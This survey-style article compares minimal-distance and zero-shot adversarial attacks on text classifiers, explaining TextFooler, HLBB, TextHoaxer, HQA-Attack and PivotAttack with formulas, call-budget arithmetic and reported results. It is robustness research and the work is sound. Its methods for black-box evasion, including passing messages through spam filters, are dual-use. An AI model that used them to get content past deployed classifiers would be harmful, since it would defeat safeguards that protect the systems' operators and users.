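# Closest perturbation or first success: minimal-distance and zero-shot adversarial attacks on text models

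## Perturbed queries, embedding distance and the two aims of an attack

An adversarial attack on a text model tests its robustness by changing an input in a way that should not affect the model's answer, then checking whether the answer changes. For example, suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative correctly labels "The film is a delight from start to finish" as positive, but labels "The film is a joy from start to end" as negative. The two reviews mean the same thing, so the second label is the classifier's error.

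The classifier in this example is the target model, the first review is the original text, and the second is the perturbed query, which the attacker submits in place of the first. Each submission to the target model is one model call, and papers usually report the total as the "query count". *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which studies attacks on language models used as classifiers, counts a perturbed sentence as adversarial if it preserves the original meaning and the model misclassifies it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) requires that a typical person would still classify the text correctly and that the model does not. Definitions have varied enough to make results hard to compare, so *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed that a successful text must both make the model err and meet a set of linguistic constraints,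 which may concern its meaning, its grammar, its overlap with the original and whether it would make a human reader suspicious.

Many rewordings of a review may flip its label. An attacker can search for the one closest to the original, or write a single plausible rewording and submit it to see whether it works.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker's options depend on how much of the target model they can see. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. This includes the gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may include confidence scores or consist of only the final label. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*,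 call the labels-only case the hard-label setting. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also assumes this setting, with no access to gradients, architecture or probabilities, but it gives the attacker 50 "victim texts" as auxiliary data.

An attacker learns much more from scores than from labels. Suppose the target model is 97 per cent confident that the review is positive, and swapping "delight" for "joy" lowers this to 71 per cent. An attacker who sees the scores learns from one model call that this word matters, while one who sees only labels reads "positive" both times and learns almost nothing. Methods for estimating word importance work well with scores but poorly with labels. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because most single changes to a correctly classified text don't change the label.

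An attacker may also have no access to the target model before the final submission. In that case, the attacker usually relies on transfer, where a query perturbed to attack one model also succeeds against another. According to NIST, the attacker typically trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and then submits the resulting queries to the target.

The names for these levels vary between papers. In *Semantic Stealth*, Roa, Mahbub and colleagues (2024) attack a sentiment classifier using its confidence scores and call this a grey-box attack. They note that two earlier attacks with the same access were called black-box. NIST reserves "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

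| Access | What the attacker sees | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Architecture, parameters, gradients | White-box |
| Scores | The label and the confidence for each submitted text | Score-based; black-box in NIST, grey-box in Roa and colleagues |
| Labels | The predicted label only | Hard-label, decision-based; black-box |
| None | Nothing until the final submission | Transfer attack |

### Embedding distance

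To speak of the closest text, an attacker needs a way to measure how far apart two texts are. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

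Embedding distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both vectors have length 1, since √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the cosine similarity is also 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Length doesn't affect the distance, so (2, 0) is as far from (0.8, 0.6) as (1, 0) is. The arithmetic is the same for vectors from real encoders, which have hundreds of entries.

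*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), a study of how examples in a prompt affect a language model, measured the embedding distance between original and perturbed inputs. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, the cosine similarity was 0.919, a distance of about 0.08. On the easy and medium parts of ProverQA, a set of reasoning problems, the distances were about 0.04 and 0.05. These edits were meant to preserve the task, so distances below 0.1 are roughly what light, harmless rewording produces under that encoder. Another encoder could give quite different distances for the same texts.

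The perturbation rate, the share of words changed, is a simpler alternative to embedding distance. Yu and colleagues use it as their distance. Two of the film review's nine words changed, so its perturbation rate is 2/9, or 22 per cent. Changing "delight" to "bore" would count as much as changing it to "joy", which is why their attack draws its substitutes from a list of near-synonyms. The rate also compares texts position by position, so it has no clear value for a free paraphrase of a different length. Embedding distance can compare any two texts, though it is disputed how well it tracks the quality a human reader would recognise. The attacker can run the encoder privately, so measuring embedding distance requires no calls to the target model.

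### The two aims

Let x be the original text, x′ a perturbed query, f(x) the target model's label for x, E the encoder and d the embedding distance. A minimal-distance attack has this objective:

minimise d(E(x), E(x′)) over all x′ in V(x), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

V(x) is the set of valid texts. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) define such a set as all texts that the permitted changes can produce from x and that satisfy every linguistic constraint, such as a minimum cosine similarity between each word and its substitute. "Closest" therefore means closest within V(x). If the attacker adds a sixth synonym for each word, a closer success may become available. Yu and colleagues write their objective in the same form, with the perturbation rate in place of d.

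A common variant caps the distance instead of minimising it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* minimises an adversarial loss subject to a distance of at most ε. The loss can be the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, plus a small margin, and it reaches zero once a wrong class leads by that margin. Any text within the cap counts as close enough, so the attack optimises for the wrong class's lead rather than for a smaller distance.

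The second aim involves no minimisation. A rewriter G, which may be a person or a language model, receives the original text and an instruction and writes one new version:

draw x′ once from G(x); the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ keeps the meaning of x

This x′ is a zero-shot perturbation because G generates it in one pass, without feedback from the target model on that text. The attacker needs at most one label from the target model, and only to learn whether the attack succeeded. "Zero-shot" has a different meaning in the "zero-shot LLM classifier" of *From Insight to Exploit*, which is a target model that classifies from an instruction alone, without training for the task. An attacker can run a long trial-and-error search against a zero-shot classifier, or send a zero-shot perturbation to a classifier trained on thousands of labelled reviews.

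The definition of "keeps the meaning" must be independent of f. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) sets four conditions for a successful rewrite: its similarity to the original reaches a threshold, a yes-or-no check confirms that the core assertion is unchanged, the text is coherent, and the target model's label is wrong. None of these conditions depends on the number of earlier drafts, so they suit a single draw as well as a search. Similarity matters only for meeting the threshold, so if the threshold is 0.85, a rewrite at 0.95 counts the same as one at 0.86.

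Language models now do much of this rewriting. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), a study of systems that choose which language model should answer a query, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to perturb each query at five levels: typing errors, word changes, changes of syntax, paraphrase and rambling. It requested ten versions at each level and kept five distinct ones. In *Robustness of Prompting* (2025), the language model under study wrote the perturbed questions itself, given the original question and a named type of error. That paper calls all the results "adversarial examples" while acknowledging that some do not make the model fail. Under the second aim above, those would be failed attacks.

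A small case shows where the aims part. Suppose that three valid rewordings of a review exist, all of which keep its meaning:

| Candidate | Embedding distance | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | No |
| B | 0.09 | Yes |
| C | 0.21 | Yes |

The first aim selects B. Candidate A is closer but does not make the target model err, and C does but is more than twice as far away as B. If all three are equally likely, a single draw from G succeeds two times in three, and the successful texts lie at an average distance of 0.15. If the attack instead caps distance at ε = 0.10, only B qualifies, while at ε = 0.25 both B and C do.

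The two aims also require different numbers of model calls. To be sure of finding B, an attacker can sort the candidates by distance without querying the target model, submit A, see it fail, then submit B and stop. That takes two calls, while the single draw takes one. The difference is small with three candidates, but the number of calls needed for certainty grows with the number of failures closer than the first success.

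The aims also lead to different measurements. Over many original texts, the attack success rate of single draws estimates how often the rewriter's first version works. An exhaustive minimal-distance attack would succeed on every text for which V(x) contains any success, so its success rate depends as much on how broadly the attacker defined V(x) as on the target model. Distance is a more informative measure for such an attack.

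### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

The contrast began with work on images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) sought the smallest change to an image's pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label, and approximated it by iterative optimisation because the exact solution was too hard to compute. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead took a single step of fixed size, using the gradient to move every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that would raise the error. On handwritten digits, one such step drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9 per cent. Like a zero-shot perturbation, this method needs little computation, but it still uses the target model's gradient, whereas the text rewriter uses no information from the target model.

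Both image methods rely on being able to move from one image to another in very small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text doesn't allow such steps, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "delight" to "joy". *SemAttack* (2022) works around this by taking gradient steps on the vectors that represent the words inside the model, then picking for each position the permitted word whose vector is closest to the shifted one. One weakness of such methods, according to Roa and colleagues, is that some points in the vector space correspond to no word, and the nearest real word may lie in a different direction from the one the gradient indicated. Another is that a small step in the space may change the text conspicuously unless the space preserves similarity of meaning.

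Trying every candidate instead is impractical because there are too many. In a ten-word sentence with five possible substitutes for each word, every position has six options, counting the original word. This gives 6^10 = 60,466,176 texts, including the original sentence. The formula of Yoo and colleagues, (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each, excludes the original and gives 60,466,175. Submitting them all at ten model calls a second would take seventy days. A twenty-word sentence with the same number of substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion versions.

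The call budget, the largest number of model calls allowed for one original text, is in practice far smaller than sixty million. When Yoo and colleagues compared search methods under limited budgets, the highest limit was 20,000 calls for a single review, enough to test 0.03 per cent of the versions of the ten-word sentence. Sorting the versions by distance first, as with A, B and C, helps only if a successful version comes early in the order, and it requires the attacker to run the encoder on all sixty million texts. Constraints on grammar and meaning reduce the number of candidates, but the count covers only word-for-word swaps. If the attacker also allows insertions, reordering and paraphrase, the number of candidates has no natural limit.

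Minimal-distance attacks therefore use heuristic search, which, as Yoo and colleagues note, cannot guarantee the best solution. Such an attack returns the closest successful perturbation it found within its call budget. The reported distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, and a longer search may find a smaller one.

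## The case for the closest perturbed query, and how search looks for it

An attacker could stop at the first perturbed query that makes the target model err. The main reason to look for a closer one is that it is more likely to keep the original's meaning. If a review and its perturbed version differ by one near-synonym, the sentiment is unlikely to have changed, and a reader can check the pair quickly. With a dozen changed words, the label counted as an error may be correct for the perturbed review. A closer text is also more likely to escape notice. Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, reason that people can perceive a changed word, so they define the best adversarial text as the one semantically closest to the original.

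A small human test fits the argument about meaning. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks on 50 film reviews from each of two collections and asked ten volunteers to label the altered texts. On IMDB, which contains long reviews, the volunteers correctly labelled 88.6 per cent of the texts from the attack that generally stays closest to the original and 84.4 per cent from the one that strays farthest. The other two attacks fell in between, in the expected order. On MR, which contains single-sentence reviews, the closest attack again did best, at 87.4 per cent, but the two most distant attacks swapped places. These gaps are small, given that each attack was tested on only 50 texts per collection and each text is therefore worth two percentage points.

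Liu and colleagues accept that someone trying to defeat a deployed system may not need polished texts with imperceptible changes. But they argue that quality matters for other purposes, such as evaluating a model, explaining its errors or producing extra training data. A garbled text that fools a classifier is poor evidence that the classifier has a weakness on ordinary writing.

Distance also separates attacks whose success rates are nearly the same. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) lists three attacks on the same IMDB classifier. The first had a success rate of 97.0 per cent and changed 14.7 per cent of the words, the second had a success rate of 99.8 per cent and changed 2.9 per cent, and the third had a success rate of 100 per cent and changed 3.7 per cent.

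The same holds for comparing target models. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT, a language model from Google, then retrained it with adversarial texts added to its training data and attacked it again. On MR, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent, and the share of words the attack had to change rose from 16.7 to 21.0 per cent. A success rate would not show the second gain in robustness. Distance can't replace the success rate, though, because papers average it over successful attacks only, which leaves out the texts on which the attack failed. When Liu and colleagues attacked a news classifier protected by a defence called HotFlip, its accuracy under attack was 21.7 per cent, against 2.8 without the defence, yet the successful texts were about as close to their originals in both cases.

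The last argument is logical. Write d*(x) for the distance from the original text x to the closest adversarial text in V(x), the set of valid texts. Then any success x′ in V(x) gives

d*(x) ≤ d(E(x), E(x′))

A single success at distance 0.09 conclusively refutes the claim that the target model is reliable on this review everywhere within 0.10. If an attacker submits a thousand texts closer than 0.09 and the model labels them all correctly, that shows only that the model is reliable on those thousand. If one attack succeeds at 0.14 on a text and another succeeds at 0.09, the upper bound on the minimal distance is 0.09. A successful zero-shot perturbation also gives an upper bound, which search can tighten.

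The bound holds only if the perturbed query is valid, because a query whose meaning has changed is not evidence about the target model. The bound also applies only to the encoder and the set V(x) in use, so a free paraphrase at 0.09 gives no bound on the distance to the closest word-for-word substitution.

### Search with confidence scores

When the target model returns confidence scores, an attacker can start from the original text and change it word by word, watching the score for the correct label fall. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a standard example and a common baseline in later papers.

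The method first estimates how much each word matters. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text and records the drop in confidence. If F(x) is the confidence in the correct label and x∖i is the text without its i-th word, the importance of that word is

I(i) = F(x) − F(x∖i)

Suppose the target model is 97 per cent confident that "The film is a delight from start to finish" is positive. If confidence falls to 60 per cent without "delight" and to 95 per cent without "film", then "delight" scores 0.37 and "film" scores 0.02. When deleting a word is enough to change the label, the formula also adds the rise in confidence for the new label, so the word ranks higher. The method then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

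It next takes the top-ranked word and collects up to 50 substitutes whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's. It removes substitutes with a different part of speech, then any that would push the whole text's similarity to the original below a threshold. It measures that similarity with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which most of the attacks below also use. The method then submits the text with each remaining substitute in turn. If any of these texts changes the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowered the confidence most and moves on to the next-ranked word.

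For a ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word, this takes at most 60 calls after the initial prediction, 10 for the deletions and 50 for the substitutes. An exhaustive search would take about sixty million. The difference is so large because this method treats the words one at a time, so the options at each position add up instead of multiplying. Attacks usually need far fewer calls than the maximum. MR reviews average 20 words, so with 50 substitutes per word, a review of that length could take up to 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 calls. Jin and colleagues needed only 166 on average against BERT, because the filters removed many substitutes and most attacks ended early. On IMDB, where reviews average 215 words, they needed an average of 1,134 calls.

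Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. With it, Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent. These 2019 results, on a model from 2018, are included as evidence about the search rather than about current models.

TextFooler finds a local solution, which need not be the minimum. Suppose "delight" ranks first and "start" second in the film review. No substitute for "delight" changes the label, so the method uses "joy", which lowers the confidence most. It then moves to "start", where "beginning" changes the label, so the result differs from the original in two words. Replacing only "finish" with "close" might have been enough, but the method never tries it. Deleting "finish" barely moved the score, so the word ranked low and the search ended before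 reaching it. The method also doesn't go back to test whether "joy" is still necessary. At the last position, it chooses the most similar successful substitute, given the changes already made elsewhere.

Before that final choice, similarity serves only as a threshold. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each candidate with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the text as changed so far. If the pseudocode is right, a series of small permitted changes could add up to a large distance from the original.

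A test by Jin and colleagues also shows that measures of distance can disagree, so an attacker must decide which one to minimise. When they removed the similarity threshold, the attack on BERT changed fewer words in MR reviews (14.8 per cent instead of 16.7), but the average similarity to the original, as measured by the encoder, fell from 0.65 to 0.58.

### Search with labels only

Single changes reveal little in the hard-label setting, so most attacks there start their search from a text the model already misclassifies. To find one, the attacker replaces words in the original with random synonyms until the label changes. The resulting text is usually clumsy and far from the original, so the attacker then moves it back towards the original in steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. Each model call in this second phase shows whether the step went too far.

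Maheshwary and colleagues introduced this scheme to text in 2020, in an attack later papers call HLBB or HLGA. It needs only the label, whereas an earlier genetic attack, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), relied on confidence scores. HLBB picks 30 per cent of the word positions at random and replaces each word in turn with a random choice from its 50 nearest synonyms, stopping as soon as the label changes.

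The attacker moves the perturbed text back toward the original in two steps, starting by restoring original words. For each substitute, they check whether the model would still mislabel the text if the original word were put back. They rank the restorations that pass by how similar each would make the text to the original, then apply them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.

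A genetic algorithm then works on the substitutes that remain. It keeps a population of adversarial texts and improves it in three ways:

- **Mutation** takes one substituted position and tries the original word there. If that loses the wrong label, it tries the other synonyms and keeps the successful one that gives the highest similarity.
- **Selection** picks two parents at random, with a higher chance for texts more similar to the original.
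- **Crossover** builds a child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other.

If one parent reads "a joy from beginning to finish" and the other "a delight from start to close", a child might read "a delight from beginning to finish". The attacker discards children that the target model labels correctly or that are less similar to the original than the best text so far. Maheshwary and colleagues used a population of 30 and up to 100 rounds.

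They also tested each part of the return separately, with BERT as the target model:

| Stage | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 24.3% | 0.57 |
| Plus restoring original words | 6.0% | 0.80 | 9.7% | 0.74 |
| Plus genetic algorithm | 3.1% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 0.80 |

Restoring words, the simpler of the two operations, accounts for most of the improvement on both sets of reviews. It also helps the genetic algorithm. According to Maheshwary and colleagues, that algorithm usually settles in a local optimum when it starts from too large a search space.

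HLBB changed fewer words than TextFooler despite having less access to the target model. On MR with BERT, it changed 10.7 per cent of words, compared with 16.7 per cent for TextFooler, and left the model less accurate. One explanation is that TextFooler stops at its first success, whereas HLBB uses its first success as a starting point. HLBB also had no tight call budget. A single mutation can require 51 calls, one for the original word and 50 for the synonyms, so one round with 29 children could require about 1,500.

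#### One candidate instead of a population

Ye and colleagues designed TextHoaxer in 2022 to avoid the cost of a population. It keeps a single adversarial text and describes it by a perturbation matrix P. Each row of P is the vector of the current word minus the vector of the original word in that position. If the original word has the vector (1, 0) and its substitute (0.8, 0.6), the row is (−0.2, 0.6). An unchanged word has a row of zeros. The attack looks for the matrix that minimises

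−λ₁ sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here pᵢ is the i-th row, γᵢ is its magnitude, and the three λ values are weights. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts. The second penalises substitutes that lie far from the words they replace. In the example, the row contributes 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 to this term before weighting. The third pushes the magnitudes towards zero, which favours leaving words unchanged.

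To improve the matrix, the attacker nudges it in a random direction and turns the result back into text by choosing the nearest permitted synonym at each position. Starting from the original text, they insert these synonyms one by one, largest change first, until the label becomes wrong. The matrix then moves in the direction of the nudge if the new text is more similar to the original than the current one is, and in the opposite direction if it is less similar. A second update adjusts the magnitudes, and the two updates alternate. Ye and colleagues call this gradient-based optimisation, but the gradient is that of the similarity measure, estimated by trial, and the attacker still gets only labels from the target model.

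With a limit of 1,000 calls per text, TextHoaxer's results on MR were on average 67.3 per cent similar to the originals, compared with 62.5 per cent for HLBB. HLBB changed an average of 14.5 per cent of the words under that limit, compared with 10.7 per cent in its original experiment, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same texts.

#### HQA-Attack

Liu and colleagues kept the single candidate and simplified the search. Their attack runs as follows:

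1. The attacker replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes.
2. They restore the original word that brings the text closest to the original while leaving the label wrong. HLBB ranks the restorations once, but here the attacker ranks them again after every restoration, because each one changes the value of the others. This continues until no further word can go back.
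3. They draw an order in which to improve the remaining substitutes, slightly favouring those already close to the words they replace. The chance of drawing position i is proportional to 2 − dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance between the two word vectors. With two substitutes at distances 0.1 and 0.4, the chances are 54 and 46 per cent.
4. For each substitute, they try five random synonyms of the original word and keep the one that gives the highest similarity with the label still wrong. Liu and colleagues call this the transition word.
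5. They sample five synonyms of the transition word and measure how each would change the similarity. Averaging these effects gives a direction in the vector space in which similarity should rise. This step requires no model calls.
6. They choose the synonym of the original word that lies most nearly in that direction from the transition word and still keeps the label wrong.
7. Starting again from the original text, they insert the new substitutes one at a time until the label is wrong, then return to step 2.

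The attack returns the most similar adversarial text it has seen. If three attempts to improve a text fail, the attacker goes back to one from a few rounds earlier, which may get the search out of a dead end. Restoration can take many calls. With ten changed words, it takes at least 10, if the first restoration tried always works, and at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, if only the last one does.

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks at 1,000 calls per text. All of them used the same random start, so they all succeeded on the same texts and only the distance could separate them. Each cell gives the average similarity and the share of words changed, with BERT as the target model:

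| Texts | HLBB | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film reviews (short) | 62.5%; 14.5% | 67.3%; 11.9% | 74.2%; 11.1% |
| AG, news items | 60.5%; 17.8% | 63.2%; 15.8% | 73.8%; 11.0% |
| Yahoo, questions and answers | 68.7%; 7.5% | 70.2%; 6.8% | 76.4%; 5.6% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 71.9%; 10.4% | 73.8%; 9.6% | 81.9%; 6.8% |
| IMDB, film reviews (long) | 83.2%; 5.6% | 84.7%; 5.2% | 89.2%; 3.6% |

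HQA-Attack came closest on both measures throughout this table. Against two more advanced models, T5 and DeBERTa, it still achieved the highest similarity on Yahoo but changed more words than TextHoaxer (10.4 per cent compared with 7.7 per cent for T5).

Little of the improvement depends on the more elaborate steps. In a test on WordCNN, a simpler neural network, the random starts for IMDB had an average similarity of 35.0 per cent. Restoring words and then picking a successful synonym at random raised this to 92.2 per cent. The full attack, which adds a directed search using transition words and estimated directions, reached 93.1 per cent. Across the five collections, the directed search added between 0.9 and 3.4 percentage points of similarity.

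### Working outward from the original

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, March 2026) reverses the direction of the search. The attack starts from the original text, looks for the words that keep the prediction from changing, and changes those. Liang, Xiao and colleagues argue that starting from a heavily altered text wastes calls to the model on the way back to the original and lowers the quality of the result.

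A group of words S holds the prediction in place if the target model usually keeps its label when those words stay and others disappear. To measure this, the attacker masks random words outside S and submits the result. The retention precision of S is the probability that the label survives:

p(S) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for random masked texts z that keep every word in S

The attacker wants the smallest group of words whose retention precision reaches 0.85, and builds it one word at a time. In an example from MR, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" had the highest precision of any single word but fell short of the threshold. Adding "character" passed it, so those two words became what Liang and colleagues call the pivot set.

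Each estimate requires model calls, and each stage has one candidate group for every word left to add. Finding the best group with few calls is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the poor ones. Each candidate group is a machine, and each model call on a masked text is a coin. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's precision. It makes its next calls on a leading candidate and its strongest challenger, where the ranking is least certain, and stops when their bounds have separated enough.

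KL-LUCB guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen group's precision is within ε of the best available. Liang and colleagues set δ to 0.85 and ε to 0.9, which makes the guarantee nearly empty, since it ensures only a 15 per cent chance of being within 0.9 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. A small call budget leaves little room for stricter settings. The attack first screens a text using five masked versions. If four of them keep the label, the estimated precision is 0.8 and the lower bound is about 0.69 with δ at 0.85. With δ at the more usual 0.05, the lower bound would be about 0.27, too low to support any decision.

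The search for the pivot set may use up to 80 per cent of the call budget. The attacker uses the rest to try substitutes for the pivot words. They choose from each word's 50 nearest synonyms by how similar the resulting text is to the original, and skip any candidate that changes too large a share of the words. If calls remain after the pivot words, they move on to the other words, ranked by the existing estimates.

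Liang and colleagues compared PivotAttack with seven other hard-label attacks at 100 calls per text. The table shows PivotAttack's success rate on BERT, with the perturbation rate in brackets, beside that of the most successful of the seven on each collection. HyGloadAttack and LimeAttack date from 2024 and VIWHard from 2025.

| Texts | PivotAttack | Most successful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% (1.0%) | HyGloadAttack, 9.7% (2.1%) |
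| Yahoo | 39.7% (1.9%) | VIWHard, 39.0% (2.0%) |
| MR | 47.5% (5.9%) | HyGloadAttack, 41.3% (5.7%) |
| Amazon product reviews | 15.5% (2.2%) | HyGloadAttack, 16.3% (3.3%) |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 30.6% (6.4%) | LimeAttack, 27.2% (6.1%) |

PivotAttack had the highest success rate on three of the five, tied on Yelp while changing half as many words, and lost narrowly on Amazon. Its highest success rate in the whole comparison, 93.5 per cent, was on Yahoo questions against Qwen2.5, a small language model from Alibaba, used as a zero-shot classifier. That model had classified only 23.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any attack, so its correct answers may have been easy to change. Fine-tuning it for the task raised its accuracy to 64.0 per cent and lowered PivotAttack's success rate to 46.2 per cent.

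Liang and colleagues also varied the call budget from 50 to 500 on MR and SST-2. PivotAttack led at every budget, and against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on MR its lead grew as the budget rose. They attribute this to the bandit algorithm, which can make better estimates with more samples.

The pivot words contribute less to these results than the design might suggest. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with randomly chosen words, the attack's success rate on MR against WordLSTM, an older recurrent network, fell from 50.6 to 46.0 per cent. This is probably because a group of words can be sufficient to maintain a prediction without being necessary for it. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", either word may be enough to keep the label positive, so an attack that changes only "great" can fail.

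A more serious difficulty is that the words that keep a prediction stable are often the ones most important to the text's meaning. In the review beginning "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the pivot set was "hard" and "resist", which Liang and colleagues describe as the point where "modification destroys the positive sentiment". If a change destroys the sentiment, the target model is right to change its label and the attack has failed. The synonym filter is supposed to prevent this, but PivotAttack changes the words for which a poor synonym alters the meaning most.

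PivotAttack's success rates can't be compared with HQA-Attack's distances. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Yelp with BERT, the random start left the model with 0.6 per cent accuracy. Nearly every attack succeeded, so the experiments tested how close to the original text an attack could get. Liang and colleagues limited the share of words an attack could change and allowed a tenth as many calls, so they tested how often an attack could succeed. HQA-Attack was not among the seven methods they compared with PivotAttack, and whether working outward would beat the best method that works inward is still untested.

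### Why none of these searches certifies the minimum

None of these heuristics can certify that its result is the closest adversarial text. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PivotAttack may miss better pivot sets because it builds its set greedily. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to greedy hard-label search in general and samples combinations of positions instead, but sampling can't certify the closest text either.

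To certify that a successful text is the closest one, the attacker would have to submit every valid text closer to the original and see the correct label each time. This is sometimes feasible when distance is measured by perturbation rate. In a ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word, there are 50 texts with one changed word. If all 50 fail, a success with two changed words has the lowest possible perturbation rate. To certify a success with three changed words, the attacker must also rule out the 45 × 25 = 1,125 texts with two changed words.

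A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has 1,000 one-word variants and 475,000 two-word variants. HQA-Attack changed about 11 per cent of the words in MR reviews, or roughly two words in 20. Certifying that no one-word change would have worked on a typical review would therefore take about 1,000 calls, which is HQA-Attack's entire budget. If distance is measured between embeddings, checking only the one-word variants is not enough, because two mild substitutions can lie closer to the original than a single strong one.

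## The case for a zero-shot perturbation, and what it gives up

Even without certifying its result, a search can take hundreds of model calls for one review, and some attackers stop much sooner. In *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), the attacker samples words close to the one under attack and uses the target model's responses to estimate a promising direction in the vector space. If one of the sampled words flips the label, the attacker accepts it and skips the remaining calls. The attack in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022), however, keeps searching if its first successful text has more than one changed word, looking for a success with fewer changes.

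*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) gives a financial reason for stopping early, though it deals with images and sounds. The attacker alters an input to move its embedding towards a chosen target. Closer alignment takes more calls, and commercial providers charge for each one, so most of the experiments ended once the alignment was enough to fool a zero-shot classifier. This attack reduces the distance to a target, whereas a minimal-distance attack on text reduces the distance from the original, but the same reason for stopping early applies. The alignment needed depends on the purpose. Misleading a model that generates images took closer alignment than misleading a classifier, and extra calls raised the success rate on that harder task to 38 per cent.

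These attackers still rely on feedback until their first success. A zero-shot attacker also gives up feedback and submits a single text.

### Why one attempt can be enough

The simplest argument for a zero-shot perturbation is that it costs less. *Adversarial Illusions* gives a price of $0.0025 per image for one of Google's embedding models. At that price, attacking a thousand inputs costs $2,500 with a search of 1,000 calls per input, and $2.50 with one call per input. Prices for text differ, but the search would still cost 1,000 times as much.

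Calls can also expose the attacker. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* cites limited resources and the risk of detection as reasons to restrict the number of calls per text. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) adds that attackers often can't get feedback at all. A classifier usually runs inside a larger system, and outsiders may see what the system does without seeing the classifier's output. Someone who sends a message through a spam filter, for example, may never learn how the filter labelled it. A zero-shot perturbation can still fool the classifier in such cases because it doesn't need the feedback that trial-and-error search relies on.

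Whether distance matters depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer needs only one version of the message that keeps its meaning and reaches the inbox, however far it is from the original. An auditor may want to refute the claim that a classifier handles every faithful rewording of a review. One counterexample is enough, and a faithful rewording at distance 0.21 refutes the claim as well as one at 0.09.

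Making one attempt per text also lets an auditor cover more texts. With 1,000 calls available, a search like HQA-Attack could use all of them on one review and return one failure very close to the original. If a rewriter's first version works 10 per cent of the time, the same 1,000 calls would find about 100 failures on 100 different reviews. Those would better show which kinds of review cause failures, provided someone checks whether the 100 rewritten texts keep their meaning.

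*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), by contrast, argues that attackers will accept long delays to get a better result. Its black-box attack on a classifier with 14 classes took 107 hours of preparation and then about 15 minutes for each text. Someone preparing a single important message could plausibly accept this, but someone sending thousands is less likely to. Extra time also doesn't help when the target model returns no output to the attacker.

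### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who writes only one version loses control over how far it lies from the original in the vector space. They can ask the rewriter to change at most two words, but that doesn't determine the distance. A similarity threshold can reject a text that is too far away, but then the attacker has nothing to submit.

They also don't learn how close the nearest failure is. Suppose two classifiers both mislabel a rewrite at distance 0.21. One might fail at 0.05 and the other not until 0.20, yet the test gives them the same score.

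A zero-shot attack also makes only one attempt per text. At a success rate of 10 per cent, it finds no adversarial example for 90 texts out of 100, and a failed attempt is weak evidence that no other rewording would have worked.

Finally, the attack doesn't adapt to the target model. In the review "The film is a delight from start to finish", a rewriter without feedback may change "start" and "finish" while the label depends entirely on "delight". Changing the wrong words can weaken the attack. TextFooler did far less damage to BERT when it changed words at random. A capable rewriter may do better than chance, since it can often tell which words carry the sentiment, but it still has to guess which ones a particular model relies on.

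### PromptAttack

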